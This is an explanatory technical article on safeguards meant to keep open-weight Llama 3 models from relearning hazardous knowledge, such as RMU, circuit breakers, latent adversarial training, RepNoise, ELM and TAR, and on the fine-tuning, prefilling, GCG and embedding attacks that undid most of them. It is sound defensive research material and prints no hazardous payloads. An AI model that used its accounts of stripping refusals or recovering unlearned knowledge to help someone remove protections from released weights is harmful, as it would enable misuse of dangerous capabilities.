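# Tamper-resistant safeguards and unlearning on Llama 3 weights: the defences, the tests that undid them, and what they show about released models

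## What does it take to protect a model whose weights anyone can download?

A tamper-resistant safeguard is a change a developer makes to an AI model before publishing it, meant to keep the model from helping with dangerous tasks even after strangers have retrained it. Developers need such safeguards for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. From 2024, researchers built them for large language models, mostly on Meta's small model Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Other researchers then tried to remove them and usually succeeded with modest further training.

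### Weights, activations and fine-tuning

A language model takes in text and computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Its weights are the numbers it uses to compute these probabilities, and the smallest Llama 3 model has about eight billion of them. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's technical paper, describes how the company set the weights in two stages. In pre-training, the model learned to predict the next token across roughly 15 trillion tokens of text, and picked up large amounts of knowledge as a result. Post-training then taught it to follow instructions, using example answers and pairs of better and worse answers. This second stage includes refusal training, which teaches the model to decline harmful requests.

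The 8B model represents each token as a vector of 4,096 numbers, which 32 layers in turn read and add to. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. Its values are among the model's activations, which change with every input while the weights stay fixed. Several of the safeguards retrain the weights until the activations on hazardous text no longer contain anything useful.

Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of texts. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, write it as a search for a change Δθ to the weights θ that minimises

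−Σ log p(aᵢ | sᵢ, uᵢ; θ + Δθ),

where uᵢ is a user's message, sᵢ the standing instructions that come before it, and aᵢ the answer the trainer wants. In plain terms, the trainer nudges the weights until the wanted answers become likely. Each nudge is a gradient step, and papers usually state an attacker's budget as a number of steps. Full fine-tuning may move every weight. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes the original weights and learns a small correction to some of the weight matrices, in the form of a product of two thin matrices. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 entries, a correction of rank 16 has about 131,000 adjustable numbers where the full matrix has 16.8 million. That saves a great deal of memory, which puts fine-tuning within reach of people with modest hardware.

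A small amount of fine-tuning can undo most of a model's refusal training. Qi and colleagues gave 330 harmful instructions to Llama-2-7b-Chat, a predecessor of the Llama 3 models, and had GPT-4 grade the answers from 1 to 5 for harmfulness. Before fine-tuning, 0.3% of the answers got the worst grade. After five gradient steps on ten harmful examples, 50% did, and with 50 or 100 examples about 80% did. The rate for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, which the team could fine-tune only through the company's paid service, rose from 1.8% to 88.8% for less than 20 cents. Even a single pass over Alpaca, a popular and harmless instruction-following dataset, raised the Llama model's rate to 16.1%. Ten examples can hardly have taught the model how to help with eleven categories of misuse, so it must already have had those abilities, and refusal training had only suppressed them.

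A company that keeps its weights private can screen prompts and answers, watch accounts for suspicious use, and cut people off. These defences run on the company's own computers, so someone who downloads the weights and runs the model elsewhere can leave them out. Alongside Llama 3, Meta published a filter called Llama Guard 2, which Hugging Face's *Welcome Llama 3* describes as a fine-tuned version of the 8B model. Businesses can run it for protection, but attackers will leave it out. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) notes that such guard models remain useful in deployment but cannot stop anyone from changing the weights. The developer also cannot recall or patch copies that people have already downloaded.

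So any protection the developer wants must be in the weights themselves and survive changes to them. Developers have not always tested for that. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) note in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* that the red-teaming (attacking its own models to find weaknesses) Meta reported doing before the Llama 2 and Llama 3 releases did not include tampering.

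### The security problem

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the TAR defence, sets out the problem formally. The defender first releases a model with weights θ_G, where G is the safeguard. An attacker with unrestricted access to those weights but limited computing power then changes them into new weights θ′_G. The defence is judged on safety, S, and capability, C. Safety should be high both before the attack, S(θ_G), and after it, S(θ′_G). Capability is measured on the model as released, and C(θ_G) has to be high for people to want to use the model.

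Without the capability condition, the problem is trivial, as Tamirisa and colleagues point out. A defender could overwrite all the weights with random noise. The resulting model would contain no information about pathogens, and a few hundred steps of fine-tuning would not add any, because the attacker would in effect have to pre-train a model from scratch. The model would be perfectly tamper-resistant but useless. Less extreme safeguards can also gain some of their robustness by damaging the model, so a robustness figure means little without the capability figure next to it.

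Attackers, like defenders, risk damaging the model's general abilities, and an attack that ruins the model gains them little. *TamperBench* (2026), a framework for testing models under tampering attacks, counts an attack as successful only if the model complies with more unsafe requests and largely keeps its general abilities. *TamperBench* treats this as a practical check and does not claim that every real attack must meet it. That seems right, since someone after one narrow piece of information might accept a model that has become bad at everything else.

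The formal threat model allows the attacker any amount of computing power short of a significant fraction of the original pre-training compute, on the reasoning that someone who could spend that much could train an unsafeguarded model anyway. Tamirisa and colleagues give an example budget of 500 fine-tuning steps. If each step processed 100,000 tokens, 500 steps would cover 50 million, about three millionths of what Meta used in pre-training. A safeguard could therefore pass every test at the example budget and still be untested across almost the whole permitted range.

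There is a similar gap between average and worst-case results. Suppose 25 of 26 attacks leave a model at 25%, the level of guessing, on a test of hazardous knowledge, and one restores it to 70%. The average is under 27%, but an attacker needs only the one that worked. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024, a group that overlaps with the 2023 fine-tuning team) separates accidental removal of the safeguard by an ordinary user, as in the Alpaca experiment, from deliberate removal by a determined adversary. An average is informative about the accidental case, but only the worst case counts against a determined adversary, who is the concern in most of the argument over releasing weights.

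No defence can be guaranteed to withstand every attack, and Qi and colleagues do not ask for one that is. They compare tamper resistance to burglary ratings for safes. A safe rated TL-15 must hold out for 15 minutes against an expert with a limited set of common tools, so a buyer knows what the rating covers. A claim of tamper resistance should likewise specify the kind of attack and its budget. Fine-tuning is only one kind. Che and colleagues use "tampering" for any modification of weights or internal activations, including pruning (deleting some of the weights) and directly perturbing the activations while the model runs. Tamirisa and colleagues limited their claims to fine-tuning.

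### Unable or unwilling

Much of the confusion in this field comes from conflating two kinds of safeguards in the weights, refusal training and unlearning. Refusal training teaches a model not to answer certain requests but leaves the knowledge from pre-training in place, so an attacker only needs to undo the refusals. Unlearning is meant to remove the knowledge itself. The developer trains the model to lose whatever a forget set of texts contains, and uses a retain set to represent everything that should stay the same. If unlearning works as intended, an attacker gains nothing by getting past the model's refusals.

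*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) originally proposed unlearning hazardous knowledge for closed models behind an API, the interface through which customers send requests to a company's servers. The provider would unlearn the knowledge before serving the model, so that a clever prompt had nothing to extract. Attackers in that setting never have access to the final weights. They do with an open-weight model, so the unlearning has to withstand considerably more.

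Unlearning also covers fewer kinds of harm than refusal training, which can include any category the developer thinks of. Deleting a set of facts would not stop a model from writing harassment, for example. Deleting dual-use facts also hurts defenders along with attackers. Li's team left chemistry out of its unlearning experiments because it doubted that the benefit outweighed the loss of general ability. And a model that can search the web may still be able to supply facts that were deleted from it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists this problem as unsolved.

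### How to read the benchmarks

Nearly everyone measures hazardous knowledge with WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. The version most papers use has 3,668 multiple-choice questions, which *ICCU* (2026), a later unlearning paper, breaks down into 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. (One version of the original paper gives a total of 4,157.) Each question has four options, and the model's answer is the letter to which it assigns the highest probability. Guessing therefore scores 25%, and successful suppression should bring the model's score down to that level. A score well below 25% would be suspicious, since a model must somehow detect the right answer to avoid it so reliably.

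WMDP is called a proxy because its questions cover knowledge that is a precursor, neighbour or component of the hazardous kind, which let Li and colleagues avoid publishing a collection of dangerous facts. They checked the public biology questions against 122 that reviewers had removed as too sensitive to print. Two models scored about the same on both sets, before and after unlearning, which is decent evidence that the public questions track the private ones. A high score doesn't show that a model could help anybody build a weapon, which would also take the ability to combine facts into a working sequence of steps, as the same paper acknowledges. Low scores also need careful interpretation, because Qi and colleagues found that WMDP accuracy is sometimes uncorrelated with whether a model has really lost the knowledge.

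Scores have more room to move in biology than in the other two subjects. Tamirisa and colleagues measured undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct at 70.5% in biology, 47.8% in chemistry and 46.4% in cybersecurity. A defence can therefore lower the biology score by about 45 points before it reaches chance, and an attack can raise it by as much again. In chemistry and cybersecurity, the range is only 21 to 23 points. Chemistry also has only 408 questions, which gives pure guessing a standard error of about two percentage points, so small differences there are best ignored.

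Separate tests measure how much general capability a model retains. MMLU contains roughly 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law and medicine, again with chance at 25%. Some subjects, such as virology and computer security, are closely related to the knowledge the defender wants to remove, so Tamirisa's team excluded them when measuring what a model had retained. A model can still pick the right letter after it has stopped writing coherent paragraphs, so MT-Bench tests its written replies to questions over several turns of conversation. Another language model grades the replies out of 10. Undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 8.1 in the TAR paper.

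The usual tests for refusal are HarmBench and StrongREJECT. HarmBench is a set of harmful requests scored by attack success rate, the share of requests for which the model produces the harmful behaviour. In the TAR paper's tests, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's attack success rate averaged 72.5% across five fine-tuning attacks, so its refusals were fragile, as Llama 2's had been.

A plain yes-or-no count can mislead, because a model may stop refusing and then produce rubbish. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, found this to be common: the tricks that got past a model's refusals also tended to make it less capable. Their score takes both into account:

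score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

Here "refused" is 0 or 1, and a grading model rates the answer's specificity and persuasiveness from 1 to 5, with each rating rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A refusal scores 0, and so does an answer that complies but gets the lowest rating on both. An answer rated 4 for specificity and 3 for persuasiveness gets (0.75 + 0.5) / 2, or about 0.63. Compared with people's ratings of 1,361 responses, searching for refusal phrases overstated success by an average of 0.48 on this scale, while StrongREJECT overstated it by about 0.01. Overestimates and underestimates cancel out in those averages. The average size of the error, regardless of direction, was about 0.08 for StrongREJECT and 0.58 for the phrase search. HarmBench's classifier did nearly as well as StrongREJECT, so its results are worth taking seriously too.

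StrongREJECT has 313 prompts, chosen so that a person with internet access could answer them well within an hour. A high score therefore means that a model will comply competently, but it is almost no evidence of whether the model has rare or dangerous expertise, which WMDP is meant to approximate.

### Llama 3 as test material

Meta (2024) announced Llama 3 on April 18, 2024, in two sizes, 8 and 70 billion parameters. Each size came as a base model and a post-trained "Instruct" version. Llama 3.1 followed in July 2024 at 8, 70 and 405 billion. The names are easy to confuse because *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports results only for the July models but calls them Llama 3 throughout. The standard test model for tamper resistance is the April 8B Instruct model.

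Llama 3 8B is popular largely because it is small. Hugging Face, the platform that hosts the downloads, recommended it for development on consumer-size graphics cards. Tampering research needs many training runs. Che and colleagues, for example, tested 11 attacks against 65 unlearned models, or 715 pairings. Few academic groups could afford that many runs on a model fifty times larger.

The Llama 3 Community License also helped, because it lets people modify the model and share their versions. Meta (2024) asks users to accept it and give their contact details on the download page. Tamirisa's team and the developers of several rival methods published defended checkpoints, which are copies of the model with the safeguard already applied, and Che's team added 64 more. Sceptics can therefore attack the same file the defender made, so there is no dispute over whether a defence failed only because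 it was badly reimplemented.

This convenience has left the evidence narrow. Che's team tested only derivatives of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and cautions that other models may behave differently. Apart from one result at 70B, the findings on Llama 3 come from 8B models, and the 405B model, whose misuse would matter most, hardly figures in them. It isn't clear whether larger models would be easier or harder to protect. They tend to know more (in Li's tests a 34B model scored 76.3% on WMDP biology and a 7B model 65.5%, though they came from different developers), so there is more to suppress and more for an attacker to recover. But each step of fine-tuning takes more compute on a larger model, which helps the defender, though perhaps not by much if a few steps are enough.

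## How does unlearning through a model's internal representations work?

Running a model's training in reverse, so that hazardous text becomes less likely with each step, tends to wreck the model. Li and colleagues tried two earlier methods, LLMU and SCRUB, which push a model's outputs on the forget set away from the original outputs. On Zephyr-7B, a chat model with seven billion parameters, the MT-Bench score fell from 7.33 to 1.00 with LLMU and to 1.43 with SCRUB, on a scale that starts at 1. LLMU lowered the biology score by only four points. Most later methods instead target the activations in the middle of the network. A model has to represent a topic internally before it can write about it, so disrupting the representation should block the output however the user words the request.

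### Misdirection (RMU)

Representation Misdirection for Unlearning, or RMU, is the usual baseline in later papers. Training starts from two copies of the model, one frozen and one whose weights will change. The developer picks a layer ℓ and draws a random vector u of length 1 with no negative entries, which stays fixed throughout. Let h(t) be the changing model's activation at layer ℓ on token t, and h₀(t) the frozen model's. The loss is then:

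L_forget = average of ‖h(t) − c·u‖² over tokens t in the forget set

L_retain = average of ‖h(t) − h₀(t)‖² over tokens t in the retain set

L = L_forget + α · L_retain

Here ‖·‖² is squared distance, c sets the length of the target vector, and α sets how heavily damage to harmless text counts.

Suppose activations had two entries instead of thousands. Let u = (0.6, 0.8) and c = 10, so the target is (6, 8). Let a hazardous token have the activation (2, 1). The forget loss is (2 − 6)² + (1 − 8)² = 65. Its gradient with respect to the activation is 2 × (−4, −7) = (−8, −14), and a step of size 0.1 against the gradient moves the activation to (2.8, 2.4), where the loss is 41.6.

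In real training, an activation moves only when the weights that produce it change, and those weights also process harmless text. Say this update shifts a harmless token's activation from (1, 3) to (1.2, 3.1). The squared distance is 0.05, but with α at 1,200, the value Li's team used for Zephyr-7B, it adds 60 to the loss. That is more than the 23.4 by which the update reduced the loss, so the next update will mostly pull the harmless activation back. Over a few hundred updates, the weights change in ways that move hazardous activations a long way and harmless ones very little.

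Li and colleagues found that they could compute the loss at one layer and update only that layer and the two before it. In Zephyr-7B, they updated only the MLP blocks of layers 5 to 7, where they expected factual knowledge to be stored. The forget set was made up of the biology papers that the WMDP questions were based on and GitHub passages on offensive hacking. The retain set was Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They had also gathered harmless biology and computing texts for the retain set, but RMU worked better with unrelated text. By their account, text similar to the forget set let the model relearn what it was supposed to forget, which is a bad sign for anyone who plans to release the weights.

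The results were good on the model as released. Zephyr-7B fell from 63.7% to 31.2% on WMDP biology and from 44.0% to 28.2% on cybersecurity, while its MMLU score fell by one point. Yi-34B and Mixtral-8x7B, the paper's two larger models, behaved similarly. But the damage to neighbouring subjects was considerable. Zephyr's score on MMLU's virology questions dropped from 52.4% to 25.9%, which is chance, although college biology lost only five points. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) criticises RMU for perturbing activations without regard to which features they contain, even where hazardous and harmless knowledge overlap.

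The direction of the push matters less than its size. In an earlier version of the method, called CUT, Li's team steered activations towards those of a novice. They then found that the benefit came from making the activations longer, and that a random direction worked as well. *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (2024) likewise concludes that RMU works when c exceeds the normal length of the forget-set activations. It proposes Adaptive RMU, which sets the target's length to a multiple of the original activation's length. Li's team think later layers have trouble processing the oversized activations. A likely reason is that each layer in these models rescales its input to a standard size before using it, so one huge component shrinks the rest of the vector to nearly zero.

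They also presented evidence that the knowledge was hard to get back. Linear probes, simple classifiers that try to read the right answer off the activations, did only slightly better than chance. The team also tried GCG, an automated search for a string of tokens that breaks down a model's refusals when added to a request. In a small test of two prompts, GCG got the original Yi-34B to answer both within 50 steps, while the unlearned version was still producing gibberish after 2,500. The more important result for open weights is in an appendix, where the team applied RMU to Mistral-7B and then fine-tuned it on the cybersecurity forget set. Its WMDP score recovered, and they concluded that RMU does not mitigate the risk from open models.

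### Rerouting

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, built on RMU but aimed more broadly to interrupt a model whenever it starts to produce harmful output of any kind. Their method is therefore closer in purpose to refusal training than to deleting chosen facts. They developed it on Mistral-7B-Instruct-v2 and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, so it is one of the few methods here whose original results include Llama 3.

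Their main technique, representation rerouting or RR, has no target vector. On harmful text, it penalises any resemblance between the new activation h and the original h₀:

L_RR = ReLU( h·h₀ / (‖h‖ ‖h₀‖) )

The fraction is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when the two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposed. ReLU turns negative values into zero, so moving the vectors past perpendicular doesn't reduce the loss further. The retain term is again the distance between new and original activations on harmless text. Its weight starts at zero and grows during training until it equals the rerouting term's weight at the end.

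The toy activation (2, 1) shows how RR differs from RMU. Turning it to (−1, 2) brings the RR loss to zero without changing its length, but raises the RMU loss from 65 to 85. RMU's target (6, 8) has a cosine of 0.89 with (2, 1), so moving the activation there would reduce the RR loss only slightly. Using two dimensions exaggerates the contrast, because with thousands of dimensions a random direction tends to be almost perpendicular to any given activation. The remaining difference is that RMU pushes activations toward a specific point, while RR only pushes them away from their original direction. The lengths may also end up similar, since Zou's team found that activations often grew much longer after rerouting, although nothing in the loss rewards this.

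In the team's own comparison, the RMU loss failed to converge. Drawing a new random target at every step worked when all the target's entries were positive, but not when they were centred on zero. This is probably because positive vectors point in similar directions (two vectors drawn as in RMU have a cosine similarity of about 0.75), so their average has a stable direction, while zero-centred vectors cancel out.

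Llama 3 refuses most harmful requests, which keeps it from reaching the internal state that RR is supposed to disrupt. So Zou and colleagues deleted the requests from the training data and kept only the harmful answers. They also added refusals to the retain set to preserve the model's existing safeguards.

They then tested the model on HarmBench with plain requests and nine kinds of attack. The average success rate on Llama-3-8B-Instruct fell from 38.1% to 3.8%, while the model's MT-Bench score fell only from 8.05 to 8.00. The success rate of prefilling, in which the attacker writes the first words of the model's answer, fell from 84.9% to 3.3%. Zou and colleagues argue that the defence doesn't depend on the attack, because a model needs the same representations to produce a harmful answer whichever attack is used.

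None of these attacks retrained the weights, and one of the claims soon failed even without retraining. The original tests included an attack that optimises the input embeddings, the vectors that represent the input tokens. That attack succeeded 9.6% of the time against the rerouted Llama model. A month later, *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn, 2024) made a few simple changes to this kind of attack and reported a 100% success rate against the circuit-breaker models. The original rate was evidently low mainly because the attack was weak.

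### Training under perturbed activations

If someone can restore a behaviour by nudging the activations, the developer can supply the nudges during training and teach the model to withstand them. This is latent adversarial training, or LAT. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, use a targeted version, in which the simulated adversary aims for a specific bad output instead of any mistake. Split the model into early layers f and later layers g. For an input x with a wanted answer y and an unwanted answer ỹ, each round has two steps:

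the adversary picks δ, with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, to minimise L( g(f(x) + δ), ỹ )

the defender adjusts the weights to minimise L( g(f(x) + δ), y )

L is the prediction error, δ the perturbation, and ε the limit on its size. The team usually perturbed four layers spread evenly through the network.

LAT is added to other methods. To combine it with RMU, Sheshadri and colleagues perturbed the activations just before the RMU layer to make the model predict the hazardous text well, then applied the RMU loss under that perturbation. This trains the weights to scramble the activations even when the perturbation pushes the model to recover the hazardous knowledge.

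The unlearning experiments used Zephyr-7B, and the jailbreak experiments used Llama-2-7B-chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. On the Llama 3 model, prefilling attacks succeeded 48.8% of the time before the defence, 13.5% after extra refusal training alone, and 6.8% when adversarial training, including LAT, was added. MMLU fell from 63.8% to 61.3%.

Sheshadri and colleagues tested unlearning with an attack that repeatedly retrained the model on just two texts from the forget set. On average, this closed 74.7% of the gap between the unlearned and original models without LAT, and 59.9% with it. The gain from LAT is less certain than these averages suggest. For RMU on biology, the scores after retraining were 50.3% without LAT and 43.0% with it, with standard errors of 5.8 and 7.4 points over three runs. Sheshadri and colleagues call unlearning surprisingly brittle, and say their results support but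 do not confirm the hypothesis that LAT removes the circuitry behind unwanted behaviour.

### Noise throughout the network

Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Noising*, designed their method, RepNoise, for the case in which the attacker already has the weights and the defender can no longer intervene. They built it on Llama-2-7B-Chat, with the loss

L = ℓ_stability + α·ℓ_noise − β·ℓ_ascent

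where ℓ_stability is the ordinary prediction loss on harmless text. The prediction loss on harmful text, ℓ_ascent, enters with a minus sign, so training makes harmful answers less likely. The new ingredient is ℓ_noise, which measures how far the activations on harmful text are from Gaussian noise. RepNoise applies it layer by layer through the whole network, where RMU works at a single layer. The constants α and β set the balance.

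The justification comes from information theory. Rosati and colleagues model fine-tuning as a path through the space of possible weights and estimate the probability that it reaches a harmful model in a given number of steps. They argue that this probability is lowest when the activations Z contain as little information as possible about the harmful text X, a quantity written I(X;Z). By the data processing inequality, the output Y cannot contain more information about X than Z does:

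I(X;Y) ≤ I(X;Z)

If the activations were pure noise, later layers would have nothing to decode. The estimate of the path probability is simplified, so the argument gives a reason to try the method but doesn't guarantee that it works.

In the reported tests, a classifier scored the harmfulness of the model's answers from 0 to 1. After fine-tuning on 10,000 harmful examples, the undefended model's score rose from 0.05 to between 0.72 and 0.74, depending on the strength of the attack, while the score of the model defended with RepNoise stayed at or below 0.13. When the noise term was removed from the method, the score reached between 0.70 and 0.77, so nearly all the protection came from that term. The claimed protection covers only attackers whose data come from the same distribution as the defender's. The tests included examples the defence had not seen, which suggests that it did not just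 memorise its training examples, but a real attacker can choose an entirely different dataset.

### Imitating a novice

Erasure of Language Memory, or ELM, goes back to the outputs but gives them a more sensible target than being wrong. Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues (2024), in *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models*, train the model to write about a hazardous subject the way it would if the author knew nothing about it. They get this target from the original model by putting different descriptions of the author in front of the same text. For each next token xₜ after the text x₍<t₎,

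P_erased(xₜ | x₍<t₎) ∝ P(xₜ | x₍<t₎) × [ P(xₜ | c₊, x₍<t₎) / P(xₜ | c₋, x₍<t₎) ]^η

P is the original model's probability, c₊ describes the author as a novice, c₋ describes an expert, and η sets the strength of the correction. Suppose the original model gives a precise technical term a probability of 0.6 and a vague phrase 0.4. The expert description changes these to 0.8 and 0.2, and the novice description changes them to 0.2 and 0.8. If η is 1, the adjusted weights are 0.6 × 0.2/0.8 = 0.15 and 0.4 × 0.8/0.2 = 1.6, which rescale to about 9% and 91%. LoRA corrections to the early layers are then trained to bring the model's output closer to these adjusted probabilities on the forget set and to its original ones on the retain set. Smaller models are also trained on text generated from the adjusted probabilities, which keeps their writing fluent.

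Gandikota's team tested ELM on Llama 3 from the beginning, along with Zephyr-7B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-32B. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, ELM lowered accuracy on WMDP biology from 71.3% to 32.2%, while MMLU accuracy fell from 63.7% to 61.6%. On Llama-3-70B, WMDP biology accuracy fell from 82.4% to about 32%, one of the few results at that size.

They also claim that ELM leaves the model more fluent than competing methods do when it writes about the erased subject. They measured fluency by how well another language model could predict the text, with lower scores counting as more fluent. The claim holds on Zephyr-7B, where ELM scores 10.9 and RMU 24.8, but not on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, where ELM scores 7.4 and RMU 3.0. The measure is questionable here because repetitive text is also easy to predict. They judge robustness mainly by resistance to adversarial prompts, such as those from GCG, which is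 a much easier test than retraining.

### Moving the methods to Llama 3

The original claims for these methods concerned different models, but later comparisons often put all of them on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The scores in the table's last column all come from Gandikota's tests, before any attack. The undefended model scored 71.3% in biology and 46.7% in cybersecurity.

| Method | What the training acts on | Models in the original paper | WMDP biology / cyber on Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
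|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | Activations at one layer | Zephyr-7B, Yi-34B, Mixtral-8x7B | 46.2% / 31.9% |
| RR | Activations at selected layers | Mistral-7B-Instruct-v2, Llama-3-8B-Instruct | not tested |
| LAT | Behaviour under perturbed activations | Zephyr-7B for unlearning; Llama-2-7B-chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct for jailbreaks | not tested |
| RepNoise | Activations at every layer, and outputs | Mainly Llama-2-7B-Chat | 59.9% / 44.1% |
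| ELM | Output probabilities | Zephyr-7B, Mistral-7B, Llama 3 8B and 70B, Qwen2.5-32B | 32.2% / 27.2% |

RMU did much worse here than on Zephyr-7B, where it had brought biology down to about 31%. It also lowered MMLU by seven points on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and by 22 on the base model. RMU may work poorly on Llama 3, or the settings may not have suited it. The method is sensitive to the choice of layer and of c, and a team that proposes a rival has less reason to tune it carefully. RepNoise lowered biology by only 11 points and cybersecurity by less than three, but Rosati's team had designed it to stop models from learning to answer harmful questions, which WMDP doesn't test. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) still uses RMU as its only comparison on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, so beating RMU there may be weak evidence for its method.

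### Why a low loss need not mean forgetting

There are decent reasons to expect these methods to be somewhat robust. An attacker who removes the model's refusals still gets nonsense if its activations on hazardous text are scrambled. If the information were really gone, the attacker would need data covering the facts to teach them to the model again.

The losses can be low while the facts remain in the weights. RR is the clearest case. Suppose training rotates every hazardous activation by 90 degrees, so that (2, 1) becomes (−1, 2) and (1, 3) becomes (−3, 1). Each new vector is perpendicular to its original, so the loss is exactly zero. But rotating the vectors back recovers the originals, so all the information is still there. The same construction works in 4,096 dimensions. Later layers can't process the rotated vectors correctly, so the model's output becomes incoherent, but fine-tuning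 might only need to teach the model to rotate them back.

RMU is a little different, because a forget loss of exactly zero would send every hazardous token to the same point, and the activations at that layer would no longer distinguish one fact from another. However, training stops well short of zero, and in a 32-layer model such as Zephyr-7B it leaves 29 layers unchanged, along with any facts they hold. The three altered layers could achieve most of the loss reduction by learning to recognise hazardous text and add a large vector to it. To undo that, an attacker would need to disable the recognition, which is much easier than teaching a model virology. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) describes an RMU variant whose target is the original activation plus a random vector, so the target itself contains the original information. The LessWrong post *unlearning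 via rmu is mostly shallow* later argued that RMU's effect does not go deep.

RepNoise has the strongest theory, but the practical version falls short of it. A model always computes the same activations for the same text, so training can only make the activations from many texts look like noise when taken together. The activations for individual texts could still differ, and a later layer could learn to tell them apart. ELM constrains only the output probabilities, and many different sets of weights produce the same outputs.

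All these losses are also averages over sampled text. Zou's team trained separate RR models on six categories of harm and found that protection in a new category depended largely on how close it was to the training data. An attacker can look for hazardous material that the samples missed, or phrase a request in a way that the changes to the layers don't cover.

The defender computes each loss at the weights that will be released, θ, but an attacker can then change those weights. A low loss at θ is weak evidence of a low loss at θ + Δθ, even when Δθ is small. LAT comes closest to dealing with this, but it perturbs activations within a fixed limit, and fine-tuning changes the weights that produce them. Che and colleagues list the internal differences between weak and robust suppression as an open question, and they released their defended Llama 3 checkpoints partly so that others could study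 it.

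## How does TAR train a model against its future attacker?

Unlike the methods described so far, Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR) accounts for the weights an attacker would end up with, as well as those the developer is about to release. The developer fine-tunes a copy of the model on hazardous text, measures how much hazardous ability the copy has gained, and adjusts the original so that a similar attack would add less. The developer then discards the copy and simulates another attack. Tamirisa and colleagues published TAR in August 2024, testing it on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and presented a revised version at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2025.

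The forerunner of TAR is the "self-destructing model" of Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2023). As Tamirisa and colleagues describe it, that work used meta-learning, which trains a model for how well it will do after further training. Meta-learning is normally used to find starting weights from which a model learns new tasks quickly, but Henderson's group looked for weights from which it would learn a harmful task badly. They designed their method, Meta-Learned Adversarial Censoring (MLAC), for BERT-style models, an older kind of language model used mostly to classify text. They used it to block a two-way classification task on gender-bias data, a much narrower problem than stopping a chat model from relearning virology.

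### Scrambling the activations first

TAR starts by giving the model an ordinary safeguard, which need not resist tampering at all. For hazardous knowledge, Tamirisa's team used a method of its own called Random Mapping. It resembles RMU, but each token has its own random target, and the loss covers every layer. A hash function, a fixed rule that turns an input into an arbitrary-looking number, picks a random vector r(t) for each token t. Training then minimises

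1 − | h(t)·r(t) / (‖h(t)‖ ‖r(t)‖) |

on the forget set, plus the usual prediction loss on the retain set. The fraction is the cosine similarity between the activation h(t) and its target, so the first term is zero when the two lie along the same line. If it were zero for all hazardous text, the direction of an activation would depend only on the current token, and the surrounding words would have no effect on it. A model in that state would have great trouble combining words into facts.

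Random Mapping alone gives little protection against retraining. In an ablation, Tamirisa and colleagues left out all of TAR's later training to see what Random Mapping contributed. It lowered accuracy on WMDP biosecurity from 70.5% to 27.3%, but fine-tuning attacks then raised it to 59.4% on average. Random Mapping also lowered accuracy on the unrelated MMLU subjects from 67.3% to 59.7%, so more than half of TAR's eventual drop in general-knowledge accuracy occurred before any simulated attack.

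### One round of training

The second phase repeats the following round:

1. The developer copies the current weights θ and fine-tunes the copy for 64 steps, as an attacker would.
2. At intervals along the way, for example every fourth step, the developer computes a tamper-resistance loss, L_TR, on hazardous text that the simulated attacker has not trained on. This loss is low when the attack is failing.
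3. The developer averages the gradients of these losses.
4. On harmless text, the developer computes the gradient of a retain loss at the original weights θ.
5. The developer adds the two gradients, each multiplied by its own weight, moves θ one step against the sum, and discards the copy.

For biosecurity, the team simulated six attackers. They varied in their biology texts and learning rates (the learning rate scales the size of each step), and some began on harmless text before switching to biology at a random point. The attackers trained on 80% of the forget set, and the team used the other 20% to compute L_TR. This split follows earlier work on meta-learning, which found that results suffer without it.

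The measurements in the second step save a lot of computing because a single run provides a series of attacks of different lengths. The weights after four attack steps are the result of a short attack, and those after 64 are the result of a longer one. These attacks are less varied than independent ones would be, since each continues the one before. Even with this saving, the team's 750 rounds required 48,000 steps of simulated attack on eight Nvidia A100 processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each. RMU, by comparison, needs a few hundred updates in total.

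The whole procedure searches for weights θ that minimise

λ_TR · E[ L_TR(attack(θ)) ] + λ_retain · L_retain(θ)

where attack(θ) stands for the weights after an attack that starts from θ, and E for the average over simulated attacks. The retain loss has two parts:

L_retain = prediction loss on harmless text + ‖h_θ − h₀‖²

The second part, like RMU's retain loss, keeps the current activations h_θ close to h₀, the activations at the start of this phase. Without it, accuracy on the unrelated MMLU subjects was about five points lower.

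The constants λ_TR and λ_retain set the balance between safety and usefulness. Tamirisa's team held λ_retain at 1 and tried two values of λ_TR for biosecurity. In the revised results, with λ_TR at 1, the model scored 62.5% on the unrelated MMLU subjects, and attacks raised its biosecurity score to 39.9% on average. With λ_TR at 4, the value the team chose, those figures were 54.7% and 35.2%. The heavier weighting therefore lowered the MMLU score by almost eight points and the post-attack biosecurity score by about five, so many developers would probably prefer the lighter one.

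### A shortcut through the attack

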